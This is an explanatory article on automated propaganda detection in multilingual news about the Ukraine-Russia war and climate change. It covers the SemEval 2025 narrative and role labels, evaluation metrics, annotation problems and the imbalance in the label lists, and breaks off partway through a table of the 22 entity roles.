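# Automated detection of propaganda narratives and persuasion techniques in multilingual news on the Ukraine-Russia war and climate change

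## What the systems look for and how they are scored

Automated propaganda detection is a branch of natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Researchers collect texts, mostly news articles, and ask trained readers to mark what is persuasive or manipulative in them. They then build programs to mark unlabelled articles in the same way. These programs are meant for media analysts, journalists and fact-checkers, who face far more text each day than they can read.

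Much of the work happens in shared tasks, which are public competitions. Teams build systems using labelled articles from the organisers, then run them on new articles whose correct labels the organisers withhold. SemEval is a yearly series of such competitions, and its Task 10 of 2025 covered news on the Ukraine-Russia war and climate change in Bulgarian, English, Hindi, Portuguese and Russian. The task had 310 registered teams, of which 66 submitted official results (Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval 2025 Task 10*).

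### Narratives, techniques, roles and truth

*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) starts from the Institute for Propaganda Analysis's 1938 definition of propaganda, which is roughly opinion or action by which people deliberately try to influence others towards ends fixed in advance. A classifier has only the text, which rarely reveals its author's intent, so annotators looked for rhetorical techniques instead. Later organisers added other features that a reader can find in the text. As a result, "propaganda detection" now covers several tasks, and a system that does one of them well may be useless for another.

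One task is to find narratives, which the 2025 organisers define as recurring claims, stated or implied, that promote a specific interpretation of a news topic. For example, the narrative "Russia is the Victim" includes the narrower sub-narrative "The West is russophobic". These labels are specific to a topic, so each new topic needs its own list.

A persuasion technique is a rhetorical device that can be used on any topic. The most common is loaded language, meaning words with a strong emotional charge. Using a technique does not prove that a writer is lying or even has bad intent. For example, the 2020 organisers illustrate "repetition" with Martin Luther King's "I have a dream".

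An entity role is the part an article gives to a named person, group, organisation or country. The 2025 label set has three main roles (protagonist, antagonist and innocent) with 22 finer ones beneath them. Researchers also call this entity framing, which can be confused with the older idea of a frame, the angle from which a whole article treats its subject, such as economics or politics. Two articles with an economic frame can cast the same government in different roles, one as a guardian and the other as a tyrant.

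Detecting narratives and persuasion techniques is separate from checking whether an article's claims are true. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive, while misinformation is false content whatever the motive. Identifying either requires evidence from outside the article, which the task organisers deliberately excluded. Da San Martino and colleagues included only techniques that annotators could judge without looking anything up. They left out card stacking, the selective use of facts, because spotting it would mean comparing several sources. In 2025, annotators had to rely on the document alone, and when assigning roles they could not use even common-sense knowledge from outside it.

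In the 2025 annotation guidelines, *Multilingual Characterization and Extraction of Narratives from Online News*, Stefanovitch, Mahmoud and colleagues write that they do not assume every claim matching a sub-narrative is misinformation or disinformation, since manipulators often mix legitimate claims with false ones. Two of their worked examples show how little a label can indicate about whether a claim is true.

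In the first example, a Bulgarian outlet reports on a new study that found the Arctic could lose nearly all its floating summer ice as early as 2030. The article quotes one of the study's authors and a contributor to the climate website Carbon Brief. The contributor notes that the study's best estimate for the entire summer is still around 2060. The article is labeled "Amplifying Climate Fears", and some paragraphs are also labeled "Whatever we do it is already too late". Treating these labels as markers of falsehood would misclassify a summary of climate research as disinformation.

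The second is a Portuguese report of a press conference at which Russia's ambassador to the United Nations claimed that Ukraine had staged the killings in Bucha. Annotators chose "Discrediting Ukraine" as its dominant narrative, meaning the one that best describes the article's purpose. But the headline puts the ambassador's phrase "false narrative" in quotation marks and describes Russia as reversing the accusations, which looks more like reporting a claim than promoting it. The label therefore fits the organisers' own definition poorly. An analyst who counted such labels by outlet would attribute the ambassador's opinions to the newspaper.

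### One article with its labels

The organisers explain their task with an article headlined "Killing Russian Culture". It opens with an Italian artist, Jorit Agoch, who complains that everyone in the West now regards Russia as absolute evil. It goes on to report that the Munich Philharmonic broke with the conductor Valery Gergiev and that Carnegie Hall in New York cancelled performances by the pianist Denis Matsuev. Even Dostoevsky and Tchaikovsky, readers learn, have become victims of Russophobia. These are the labels:

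| What a system has to report | Correct answer for this article |
|---|---|
| Entity roles | Russia: innocent (victim). Russian people in the West: innocent (victim). Munich Philharmonic: antagonist (bigot). Carnegie Hall: antagonist (bigot) |
| Narrative and sub-narrative | Russia is the Victim: The West is russophobic |
| Dominant narrative | The same |
| Explanation | Russia appears as a victim of Western Russophobia, and its culture is being cancelled |
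| Persuasion techniques | No label; the 2025 task did not ask for them |
| Truth of the claims | No label |

For the roles, competitors received the article with a list of the names to classify and their positions in the text. For the explanation, they received the article and its correct dominant narrative, which their system had to justify in at most 80 words.

Under the 2020 technique definitions, "wave of aggression" would plausibly count as loaded language here, and the claim that everyone in the West thinks alike would plausibly count as exaggeration.

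A fact-checker could confirm both cancellations, but the narrative could still be wrong because it also attributes a motive to them. In the guidelines, "The West is russophobic" covers statements that blame hostile reactions to Russia on Western attitudes instead of Russia's own actions. The article mentions what it calls the "special operation in Ukraine" only as the moment when the Russophobia began. The label identifies this interpretation without judging whether it is correct.

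An explanation can also present an article's claim as fact, as the climate example on SemEval's page for the task shows. The article attacks the temperature records of the Met Office, Britain's weather service. It casts the Met Office as an antagonist (deceiver) and the climate journalist Paul Homewood as a protagonist (guardian), and its sub-narrative is that the methods of measurement are faulty. The model explanation begins with "Paul Homewood claims", but its last sentence states without attribution that the Met Office cannot establish with scientific certainty that the climate is warming. A user who saw only that sentence on a dashboard could easily take it for the system's own finding.

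### The choice of subjects and the earlier tasks

Stefanovitch and colleagues chose the war and climate change because both receive extensive news coverage, are presented from several perspectives, and are highly susceptible to manipulation through artificial narratives. The climate material includes activism as well as denial, and the war material includes allegations from each side. Still, the organisers say they were particularly interested in potentially manipulative narratives and chose their sub-narratives accordingly, so much ordinary coverage of either subject will match none of the labels.

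The shared tasks that led to this one began in 2020, when Da San Martino and colleagues asked teams to find propaganda fragments in English news and sort them into 14 techniques; 250 teams signed up and 44 submitted results. SemEval's 2021 task used English memes, and in 2022 a task called CONSTRAINT asked systems to identify the hero, villain and victim in memes, roles much like the three main ones in the 2025 task. SemEval's 2023 task returned to news, now in several languages and with 23 techniques, and added genre and framing. According to SemEval's call for participants, its articles already covered climate change and the Russo-Ukrainian war, among other subjects. The 2024 task used multilingual memes and 22 techniques, and a separate competition at CLEF, a European evaluation forum, used news in five languages, including Arabic and Slovene. The 2025 shared task replaced techniques with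 roles, narratives and explanations. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) describes another 2025 competition that still used techniques, 25 in all, on parliamentary debates and social media in five Slavic languages. Because the labels, languages and type of text all change from one task to the next, a higher score in a later year is weak evidence of progress. *ProBel* (2026), a study of propaganda detection in Arabic and English, identifies the same differences as an obstacle to controlled comparison.

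### Encoder models, large language models and two ways to use them

Most of the systems in the 2025 task use one of two kinds of model. One kind, the encoder model, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". Developers first train the model on a large amount of unlabelled text by hiding words and having it predict them. XLM-R, an encoder model widely used in this field, was trained this way on text in about a hundred languages.

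To make XLM-R assign labels such as "victim" or "bigot", researchers add a small layer that converts the model's numbers into a score for each label. Mahmoud, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News*, gave XLM-R the name in question, then the headline, then the text around the name. The added layer produced a separate score between 0 and 1 for each of the 22 roles, so one name could receive several roles. XLM-R reads at most 512 tokens at a time, fewer than many articles contain, so they also tried supplying only the paragraph or sentence containing the name.

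A large language model (LLM) generates text one token at a time. Mahmoud and colleagues tested one, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The user describes the roles in a written instruction, called a prompt, pastes in the article and asks which role fits, without having to add a layer to the model.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on labelled examples. The program compares the model's answer with the annotators' answer, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over thousands of examples. Zero-shot use leaves those numbers unchanged and gives the model instructions but no worked examples. Few-shot use adds a handful of examples to the prompt. A fine-tuned model can learn how a particular team of annotators applies the labels, including the team's mistakes, but only for labels that occur often enough in the training data. A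 zero-shot model needs no labelled data and depends on the wording of the definitions and on what it learned in its original training.

People often fine-tune encoders and use LLMs with zero-shot prompting, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, but LLMs can also be fine-tuned. GATENLP, the team that came first on narratives in three of the five languages in 2025, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2.

### Precision, recall and two ways of averaging

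For a single label such as "scapegoat", precision is the share of the system's "scapegoat" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true scapegoats that the system found. A system can easily raise either one by letting the other fall. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights sentences with suspected persuasion techniques and has a slider for the minimum confidence. Raising the minimum will usually produce fewer false alarms and more misses.

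F1 combines the two numbers in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A system with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 gets an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

Micro F1 and macro F1 are two common ways to combine results for many labels into one score. Micro F1 pools the decisions for all labels and computes a single F1 from the totals. Macro F1 is the plain average of the labels' separate F1 scores, so a label with ten examples counts as much as one with a thousand.

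Suppose a test set has 200 names, of which 190 are victims and 10 are scapegoats, and each name gets exactly one label. System A labels 188 of the victims correctly and the other two as scapegoats. It labels two of the ten scapegoats correctly and the other eight as victims. For "scapegoat", its precision is 2 out of 4, or 0.50, and its recall is 2 out of 10, or 0.20, so its F1 is 0.29. System B labels the victims exactly as A does but finds six of the scapegoats.

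| | F1 for "victim" | F1 for "scapegoat" | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| System B | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

System B is three times as good at finding scapegoats. Micro F1 rises by two points, because only four answers in 200 have changed. Macro F1 rises by twenty. (With one label per name, micro F1 is simply the share of correct answers.)

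Real label sets are about as lopsided as this. In the roles data of Mahmoud and colleagues, "victim" accounts for 83.6% of all the labels under "innocent", and which of their models scores higher depends on the average used. The fine-tuned XLM-R reached a micro F1 of 0.42 against 0.38 for zero-shot GPT-4o, but on macro F1 GPT-4o scored 0.31 and XLM-R 0.24. They suggest that XLM-R saw too few examples of the rare roles to learn them, a problem that doesn't affect a model used without training examples. This is a hypothesis, though it fits the scores. Both models are old by now, so the result is weak evidence about which approach would do better today, but it shows that a claim that one model is better needs to specify the average.

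Micro F1 is also higher than macro F1 for persuasion techniques. The classifier in the browser tool scored 0.42 on micro F1 and 0.24 on macro F1, averaged over nine languages. In the Slavic corpus, where annotators marked loaded language 1,110 times and false equivalence 74 times, a simple baseline using only short character strings scored 0.34 and 0.19 for Bulgarian. Micro F1 is adequate for a user who mainly wants to detect loaded language, but a user looking for a rare technique needs the score for that technique, because macro F1 averages over all of them.

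The official rankings of the 2025 shared task use a different measure for each task, rather than either average. The organisers scored roles by the exact match ratio, the share of names for which the predicted set of fine-grained roles is exactly right. In the Met Office article, the late journalist Christopher Booker is labelled both guardian and virtuous, so a system that answers only "guardian" gets no credit for him. They scored narratives by sample F1, which is computed on each article's set of sub-narratives and then averaged over the articles. This measure gives partial credit. If a system finds "The West is russophobic" in the running example but adds one wrong sub-narrative, it has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.0, and scores 0.67 for the article. They scored explanations by how similar the generated text is to the annotators' own, so an explanation that repeats an article's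 false claim as fact can score well if the annotators' version repeats it too.

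## Writing the list of narratives for the war and for climate change

A narrative classifier can detect only the claims on its list, so the people who write the list partly determine what it finds. *PolyNarrative*, the paper on the narrative dataset (Nikolaidis, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2025), describes how the organisers of the 2025 shared task asked media analysts to rework two existing lists, one of pro-Kremlin narratives and one of contrarian climate claims.

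### The two source lists

For the war, the starting point was a working paper, *Tell Us How You Really Feel*, by Amanatullah, Balani and colleagues (2023) of the Propwatch Project, a nonprofit that teaches the public to recognise propaganda. They collected headlines, memes and video titles from two sites that debunk false stories. One was StopFake, which began as a volunteer project at a Kyiv journalism school, and the other was EUvsDisinfo, which belongs to the European Union's diplomatic service. The first batch came from the first half of 2018, and they later added material from before and after the 2022 invasion. They grouped the headlines by topic and arrived at five narratives:

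- Russia is pure, a defender of tradition and Christianity against a decadent West.
- Russophobia is rampant in the West, so criticism of Russia needs no answer.
- Ukraine is an illegitimate state, because it is really Russian, because its 2014 revolution was a coup, or because the West controls it.
- Ukraine is weak, hostile or a violator of human rights.
- No source of information deserves trust.

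Amanatullah and colleagues left out every claim that a fact-checking site had found at least half true. The war list therefore comes from debunked claims, though annotators later applied it to all kinds of articles, true or false. The researchers also warn that their sample is not statistically representative.

For climate change, the organisers started from Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*. That team began with the climate myths listed on the website Skeptical Science and added claims from earlier research. Three of its members then tested the draft on text from conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs, most of them American. They drew small samples of documents, assigned each paragraph a claim, discussed every choice and rewrote the list to make the claims overlap less. They repeated this until the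 list was stable. It has five main categories:

- Global warming is not happening.
- Humans are not causing it.
- Its effects are not bad.
- Climate solutions won't work.
- Climate science and the climate movement are unreliable.

Beneath these are 27 sub-claims, such as "It's natural cycles", and 49 narrower claims.

Coan and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true when they compiled the list, but they do divide them roughly into three groups. Many, including most of those in the first three categories, rest on faulty reasoning and count as misinformation. Others are true statements that mislead only when a writer draws the wrong conclusion from them, for example that global warming has stopped because it is cold today. A few are claims that contrarians often make but mainstream experts also make, such as that carbon capture is unproven.

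All the text in that study came from contrarian sources, and Coan and colleagues say their classifier would need more work to distinguish contrarian statements from mainstream scientific ones. That distinction matters much more for the 2025 task, because its articles came from mainstream outlets as well as "alternative" ones.

### What the analysts changed

The analysts added, split and merged labels and rewrote names and definitions, based on their daily media monitoring. Nikolaidis and colleagues asked them to phrase each label as a concrete claim where possible, such as "Renewable energy is dangerous". An annotator can then check whether a paragraph makes that claim. When the arguments on a subject were too varied for a concrete claim, the analysts used a general heading, such as "Speculating war outcomes".

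The finished war list has 11 narratives and 38 sub-narratives. The last column of the table below shows how many times each narrative appears as a paragraph label in Nikolaidis and colleagues' dataset, which covers all the task's languages except Hindi.

| War narrative | Number of sub-narratives | Example of a sub-narrative | Paragraph labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrediting Ukraine | 8 | Ukraine is a hub for criminal activities | 1,069 |
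| Discrediting the West, Diplomacy | 6 | West is tired of Ukraine | 862 |
| Praise of Russia | 5 | Praise of Russian military might | 602 |
| Amplifying war-related fears | 4 | By continuing the war we risk WWIII | 486 |
| Russia is the Victim | 3 | Russia actions in Ukraine are only self-defence | 318 |
| Blaming the war on others rather than the invader | 2 | The West are the aggressors | 282 |
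| Speculating war outcomes | 3 | Ukrainian army is collapsing | 161 |
| Negative Consequences for the West | 2 | Sanctions imposed by Western countries will backfire | 152 |
| Distrust towards Media | 2 | Ukrainian media cannot be trusted | 80 |
| Hidden plots by secret schemes of powerful groups | 0 | (none) | 53 |
| Overpraising the West | 3 | NATO will destroy Russia | 34 |

Most of the Propwatch material remains in the list in some form. The Russophobia narrative became "The West is russophobic", and the claim that Ukraine is illegitimate now falls mainly under "Rewriting Ukraine's history" and "Ukraine is a puppet of the West". Western decadence has no label of its own, although it makes up much of Amanatullah and colleagues' sample for "Russia is pure". An article claiming that the West has given up Christianity for gender theory would at best count as unspecified discrediting of the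 West. The list also gained labels for sanctions, refugees, nuclear weapons and the course of the fighting.

The climate list has 10 narratives and 36 sub-narratives. The third column gives the nearest of the five categories from 2021, though the match is often loose.

| Climate narrative | Number of sub-narratives | Nearest category in the 2021 list | Paragraph labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifying Climate Fears | 4 | No close match | 1,024 |
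| Criticism of institutions and authorities | 4 | Science and movement are unreliable (in part) | 467 |
| Criticism of climate policies | 3 | Solutions won't work | 234 |
| Criticism of climate movement | 3 | Science and movement are unreliable | 230 |
| Hidden plots by secret schemes of powerful groups | 2 | Science and movement are unreliable | 138 |
| Downplaying climate change | 8 | Not happening; not caused by humans; not bad | 135 |
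| Controversy about green technologies | 4 | Solutions won't work | 101 |
| Questioning the measurements and science | 4 | Science and movement are unreliable; not happening | 83 |
| Climate change is beneficial | 2 | Not bad | 29 |
| Green policies are geopolitical instruments | 2 | No close match | 14 |

The biggest addition is "Amplifying Climate Fears", which does not fit in a list of contrarian claims. The analysts also created a separate narrative for criticism of the EU, international bodies, national governments and politicians. They kept conspiracy theories separate from other attacks on the climate movement, whereas Coan and colleagues had merged the two before training their classifier because annotators struggled to tell them apart.

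The 2021 list includes support for nuclear energy, because contrarians often bring it up, while the news list includes the opposite view, "Nuclear energy is not climate friendly", which many environmentalists hold. The news list also has no label for the claim that people need fossil fuels, an omission that would matter for political news. In *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026) found that such claims were among the most common contrarian claims on the floor of the US Congress from 1994 onwards. By then they had revised their 2021 list, moving support for fossil fuels into a separate category and expanding the category on solutions, which had been the least developed because the original sources were think tanks and blogs.

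Nikolaidis and colleagues say that their two lists are incomplete and that other versions would be equally valid. Any list that experts write in advance will miss claims they didn't expect. NATO StratCom COE, a centre that studies strategic communications, switched to topic modelling to analyse Kremlin messaging from October 2021 to December 2023, partly to find campaigns that its earlier top-down reports had missed. Topic modelling is a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. Someone still has to read each group and work out what claim, if any, its texts share.

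### Drawing the line between neighbouring labels

Even a label phrased as a claim can require interpretation. The guidelines of Stefanovitch and colleagues illustrate "Sanctions imposed by Western countries will backfire" with a sentence about a cold winter, high gas prices and "societal unrest". The sentence doesn't mention sanctions, so the annotator has to infer the link. "There is a real possibility that nuclear weapons will be employed" can support opposite conclusions, as the guidelines note. One writer uses it to argue that the West should stop provoking Russia and another to argue that someone must stop Russia first, but both get the same label. "Ad hominem attacks on key activists" is a persuasion technique, although it is listed as a narrative. The example given is a jibe that Greta Thunberg has never done half a day's work.

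Annotators often confused "Ukraine is a puppet of the West" with "The West does not care about Ukraine, only about its interests". The organisers therefore added a rule that annotators should choose "puppet" if the text is about Ukraine and questions its legitimacy, and "does not care" if the text is about the West. For example, "Kyiv takes its orders from Washington" would get the "puppet" label, and "Washington will sacrifice Ukraine to weaken Russia" would get "does not care".

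The guidelines' example of "puppet" breaks this rule. It reports a Russian claim that the US and its allies intend to fight a proxy war "to the last Ukrainian" to contain Russia, not to protect Ukrainians. The passage is about the West and does not question Ukraine's legitimacy. An annotator who learned from this example would put the boundary in the wrong place.

"Data shows no temperature increase" and "Greenhouse effect/carbon dioxide do not drive climate change" also have word-for-word the same definition, although a person can accept that the planet is warming and still deny that carbon dioxide is the reason. The same sentence about climate protests illustrates both "Climate movement is alarmist" and "Climate movement is corrupt". A sentence about a vote in the UN General Assembly illustrates both international support for Russia and support for the invasion within Russia, where it makes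 no sense. Human annotators could raise such problems at their weekly meetings, but an LLM that receives the guidelines as a prompt has no way to do so. This may be one reason why Llama 3.1 generally did worse with the full guidelines than with the label names alone.

"Other" has two meanings. If a paragraph fits a narrative but none of its sub-narratives, the annotator must choose the narrative plus "Other". For example, one paragraph in the article attacking the Met Office's temperature records received "Criticism of institutions and authorities: Other", presumably because a weather service is neither a government nor a political figure. If a paragraph fits no narrative, the annotator leaves it blank, and if no paragraph in the article fits one, the article's dominant narrative is "Other". A developer should distinguish the two uses, because an article marked only "Other" contains nothing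 on the list, whereas many paragraphs marked "Discrediting Ukraine: Other" suggest that the list lacks a sub-narrative.

Some labels overlap even when they are carefully defined. Praise for the Russian army often comes with contempt for the Ukrainian one, so "Praise of Russian military might" and "Discrediting Ukrainian military" frequently apply to the same paragraph. Similarly, writers who call the thermometers faulty often also say that the data show no warming. Stefanovitch and colleagues recommend either rewriting such labels or telling annotators that they may use both. In 2021, Coan and colleagues dealt with the problem by dropping paragraphs with several claims from their training data. That makes a classifier easier to train, but it would have removed 15% of the war paragraphs and 12% of the climate paragraphs from the news data, because they have more than one label.

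### Which side the labels describe

By a rough count, 29 of the 38 war sub-narratives favour the Kremlin. Six favour its opponents: the three under "Overpraising the West", the two that predict Russian military failure, and "Russia will also attack other countries". The other three, on diplomacy, nuclear weapons and NATO intervention, can serve either side. Some of the 29 are also debatable, because a Ukrainian who complains that the West is weak gets the same label as a Russian who gloats about it.

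Some labels on the list lack obvious counterparts. Eight cover ways of discrediting Ukraine, but none cover ways of discrediting Russia. There are labels for distrust of Western and Ukrainian media but not of Russian media, and for praise of Vladimir Putin but not of Volodymyr Zelensky. A false report that Putin is dying, or an invented story about a Ukrainian war hero, would probably get no label.

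The threshold for praise also differs. Under the guidelines, "Praise of Russia" covers any statement that presents Russia's actions, policies or character positively, including "subtle commendation", while "Overpraising the West" covers only excessive and undue praise. One example of "Praise of Russia" is "The Russian economy is resilient and strong." The same sentence about Germany would get a label only if the annotator thought it went too far. Since annotators had to rely on the article alone, it's hard to see how they could judge that consistently.

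The imbalance is even greater in the annotations. The six labels that favour Russia's opponents make up about 5% of the war annotations in Nikolaidis and colleagues' breakdown by sub-narrative, and half of those are for "Russia will also attack other countries". The list also influenced which articles annotators saw, because the organisers searched for articles partly with phrases modelled on the labels, such as "Ukraine is corrupt". The low share therefore doesn't show that claims favouring Russia's opponents are rare in the news.

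The climate list, like the war list, has more narratives on one side. Nine mostly criticise or doubt climate science, policy and activism, and only one, "Amplifying Climate Fears", is about exaggerating the danger. That one is by far the most common, with 1,024 of 2,455 paragraph labels, but its sub-narratives distinguish less between claims. "Downplaying climate change" has eight sub-narratives for 135 paragraph labels, so an analyst can separate claims about ice from claims about sea levels. Under "Amplifying Climate Fears", about five in six sub-narrative annotations are for a single catch-all, "Amplifying existing fears of global warming", which could easily cover both a sober report on rising heat deaths and a tabloid prediction of human extinction.

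Some climate labels also mix opposing camps. "Criticism of national governments" covers statements that disapprove of how governments handle climate change, which includes both an activist's claim that ministers are doing far too little and a columnist's claim that they are doing far too much. "Whatever we do it is already too late" is grouped with the exaggerated fears, but in 2026 Coan and colleagues classed the similar claim "It's too late to fix it" as an argument for delay. Both readings are reasonable, but the choice between them would change a total for "climate alarmism".

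### What happens when a label becomes a warning

The guidelines illustrate the label "Discrediting Ukrainian nation and society" with two sentences. The first mentions long-standing corruption and a 2015 *Guardian* article that called Ukraine Europe's most corrupt nation. The second gives Ukraine's more recent rank of 104th out of 180 countries in Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. Readers can check both, and a Ukrainian anti-corruption campaigner might quote the same ranking to argue for reform. The label's definition, however, refers to statements that "aggressively undermine" the legitimacy of the Ukrainian people. The ranking alone does not do that, so the undermining would have to come from the rest of the article.

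Such sentences may still be worth labelling. Coan and colleagues argued in 2026 that a system that looks only for explicit falsehoods will miss much of the problem, because people can also mislead with true statements by leaving out context. For example, an article could list accurate facts about Ukrainian corruption to suggest that Ukraine deserves to lose. But Coan and colleagues also said that a model that classifies contrarian claims cannot detect misinformation on its own, because whether a claim misleads depends partly on its context.

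In response to both problems, the organisers, Nikolaidis and colleagues, acknowledge that their lists over-represent narratives that interest media analysts at Western institutions. They repeat the guidelines' caveat that a label does not prove disinformation, and add that whoever builds a detector is responsible for choosing its narratives ethically.

This answer is good enough for research and monitoring. Someone who wants to find every article that repeats the "puppet" claim needs a precise description of the claim, whether or not it is true. A list of Kremlin narratives also doesn't have to be balanced. Russia invaded Ukraine, and an organisation may have good reasons to track Russian messaging without giving equal attention to Ukrainian exaggerations.

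However, the organisers also have other uses in mind. Piskorski and colleagues present the task as part of the effort to detect and mitigate propaganda and disinformation, and Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest browser plugins that would help readers put the news in context. A reader who sees "Discrediting Ukraine" next to an article will take it as an accusation, regardless of the limitations stated in the dataset paper.

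Comparing news outlets makes matters worse. Suppose that two outlets each publish 20 misleading articles, one in favour of Russia and the other in favour of Ukraine. If the list covers 18 of the first outlet's articles and three of the second's, a classifier that makes no mistakes will still flag the first outlet six times as often. Better training can't fix this, because the difference comes from the list. (Whether classifiers add a bias of their own is a separate question.)

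A developer could avoid much of this by calling the product a detector of pro-Kremlin claims instead of a propaganda detector, and by showing the claim it found without a warning colour. Adding the missing counterparts to an LLM's prompt takes only a few more lines, but nobody could use the 2025 dataset to measure how well a "Discrediting Russia" label works, because it has no articles with that label.

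## Defining the roles of hero, villain, victim and scapegoat

Analysts can use one list of roles for many subjects, although they have to write a new list of narratives for each. The 2025 shared task used the same 22 roles for both the war and climate change, grouped under protagonist, antagonist and innocent. Most earlier researchers used only hero, villain and victim. Their "victim" corresponds to the whole innocent group, which the 2025 list divides into four roles, one of them also called "victim".

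### From the stage to the news

Stefanovitch and colleagues adapted the main roles from storytelling and playwriting, citing a playwriting manual by Smiley and Bert. In drama, the terms describe a character's function in the plot. NOVA Online's *Theatre Appreciation*, a college course, defines the protagonist as one side of a struggle and the antagonist as whoever or whatever is on the other side. The antagonist is often the bad guy but doesn't have to be, and the protagonist doesn't have to be good. A Macmillan literature textbook gives Macbeth as an example of a protagonist who isn't.

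The 2025 list adds a moral judgement to these terms. All six roles under "protagonist" are flattering and all twelve under "antagonist" are unflattering, so Macbeth, the protagonist of his play, would be a tyrant and therefore an antagonist. "Hero" would have been a clearer name than "protagonist", because an LLM given "protagonist" without its definition could easily pick an article's main character, even if the article is about that person's crimes.

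The closest forerunner of the 2025 list is a set of labels for memes. In *Findings of the CONSTRAINT 2022 Shared Task*, Sharma, Suresh and colleagues (2022) had annotators label the people, groups and things in about 7,000 memes on COVID-19 and US politics as hero, villain, victim or other. Some of the same researchers then studied whether a meme glorifies, vilifies or victimises each entity it refers to, in *Characterizing the Entities in Harmful Memes* (2023). Three of them, Shivam Sharma, Preslav Nakov and Tanmoy Chakraborty, later worked on the news dataset.

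Meme annotators had to find out the relevant background before choosing a role, while news annotators may not use any outside knowledge. Memes are hard to label without background, since a captioned picture means little to someone who doesn't recognise the people in it. The news list also has no "other" label, which accounts for 62% of the labels in the meme data. News annotators leave a name unmarked if it has no clear role. A classifier trained only on the marked names has no neutral examples to learn from, so on live news a separate step must first identify the names that have a role.

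The Narrative Policy Framework, a political science theory of how stories influence public policy, uses the same three characters. *The Narrative Policy Framework* (Shanahan, Jones and colleagues, 2018) describes victims as those who suffer harm, villains as those who do it, and heroes as those who provide or promise relief. It also mentions researchers who have added other characters, such as allies, opponents and "charismatic experts". *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework* (Jones, McBeth and Shanahan, 2022) also counts people who may suffer harm as victims, which makes sense for climate change because much of the harm lies in the future.

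In this framework, all three roles depend on a particular harm, so a reader has to know what an article treats as the problem before looking for the villain. With the 2025 list, a reader can recognise a spy or a bigot without first identifying the article's main problem. That makes the list easier to reuse on new subjects, but readers learn less from its labels about how the characters are connected.

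### Earlier schemes for climate news

*Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions* (Frermann, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied the three characters to 428 British and American articles on climate change. Annotators judged whether each article contained a hero (an entity that could alleviate the problem), a villain (one responsible for it) and a victim (one suffering from it). They named an entity only if the article was explicit about its role, and they had to ignore their own opinions. For example, they had to label Donald Trump a hero if an article presented him as someone who could mitigate climate change.

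The researchers then sorted more than 2,000 entities into ten categories, such as industry, legislation and the general public. Governments and politicians appeared most often, usually as villains, but they were also the most common heroes. Right-leaning outlets were more likely to cast environmental activists and legislation as villains, and industry as a hero or victim. Left-leaning outlets mostly cast industry as the villain. These differences are plausible, but there are few examples for each combination of outlet, category and role, and the annotators often disagreed about the roles.

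A reader can easily mistake an article's subject for its victim. *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (Otmakhova and Frermann, 2025) gives the example of an article about rising temperatures and animals. The article has no victim because its author thinks the animals benefit from the warmth, though the obvious reading is that they are victims. Its heroes are scientists who doubt the climate threat, and its villains are environmental activists.

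Otmakhova and Frermann allowed at most one main hero, one main villain and one main victim per article, and recorded which of them the article focuses on. The focus distinguishes an article that mainly praises activists from one that mainly attacks the government, even when both have activists as the hero and the government as the villain. They also labelled whether each article supports or obstructs a solution, and its underlying view of society, for example that people should act collectively or that nobody needs to intervene. The 2025 list of roles has no equivalent of any of these.

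Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *IRON-Meme* that hero, villain and victim cover only the moral side of a portrayal, so they add pairs of roles for intelligence (sage and fool), appearance (charmer and monster) and power (winner and loser). In one of their examples, a climate change denier is portrayed as the sage who asks apparently clever questions, and a climate activist as the fool who can't answer them.

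| Scheme | Texts | Roles | Who or what can have a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | About 7,000 memes on COVID-19 and US politics | Hero, villain, victim, other | Any person, group or thing in the meme |
| Frermann and colleagues | 428 climate articles | Hero, villain, victim | Any entity, including the environment |
| Otmakhova and Frermann | 100 US climate articles | At most one main hero, villain and victim | Categories such as government or science experts |
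| Bollici and colleagues | 1,110 political memes | Nine, in four dimensions | Social identities such as "climate activist" |
| Stefanovitch and colleagues | News on the war and climate change | 22, under three main roles | Named entities central to the story |

The 2025 list partly covers intelligence. "Incompetent" is close to "fool", although it requires that the person's mistakes cause harm. "Sage" has no counterpart, so when an article presents an expert as wise, annotators have to either treat the expert as a moral figure or leave the name unmarked. In the article about the Met Office, the climate journalist who disputes its temperature records is a "guardian".

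### The 22 roles

The definitions below are shortened, and the examples come from Stefanovitch and colleagues.

| Main role | Fine-grained role | The article presents the entity as | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist | Guardian | Protecting people or values | Firefighters in a disaster |
| | Martyr | Sacrificing its well-being or life for a cause | A journalist who risks death to expose corruption |
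| | Peacemaker | Working to end a conflict | Diplomats who broker a peace deal |
| | Rebel | Fighting for major change or liberation | Mahatma Gandhi |
| | Underdog | Struggling against stronger forces | A small country that stands up to a large one |
| | Virtuous | Fair, honest and morally upright | A judge known for fairness |
| Antagonist | Instigator | Starting conflict or provoking unrest | A politician who incites violence |
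| | Conspirator | Plotting in secret | The Watergate conspirators |
| | Tyrant | Abusing power and oppressing people | Kim Jong-un |
| | Foreign adversary | Acting against another country's interests | A state accused of election interference |
| | Traitor | Betraying a country or cause | A soldier who defects to the enemy |
| | Spy | Secretly gathering and passing on information | Aldrich Ames, who spied for the Soviet Union |
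| | Saboteur | Deliberately damaging or obstructing something | An insider who tampers with infrastructure |
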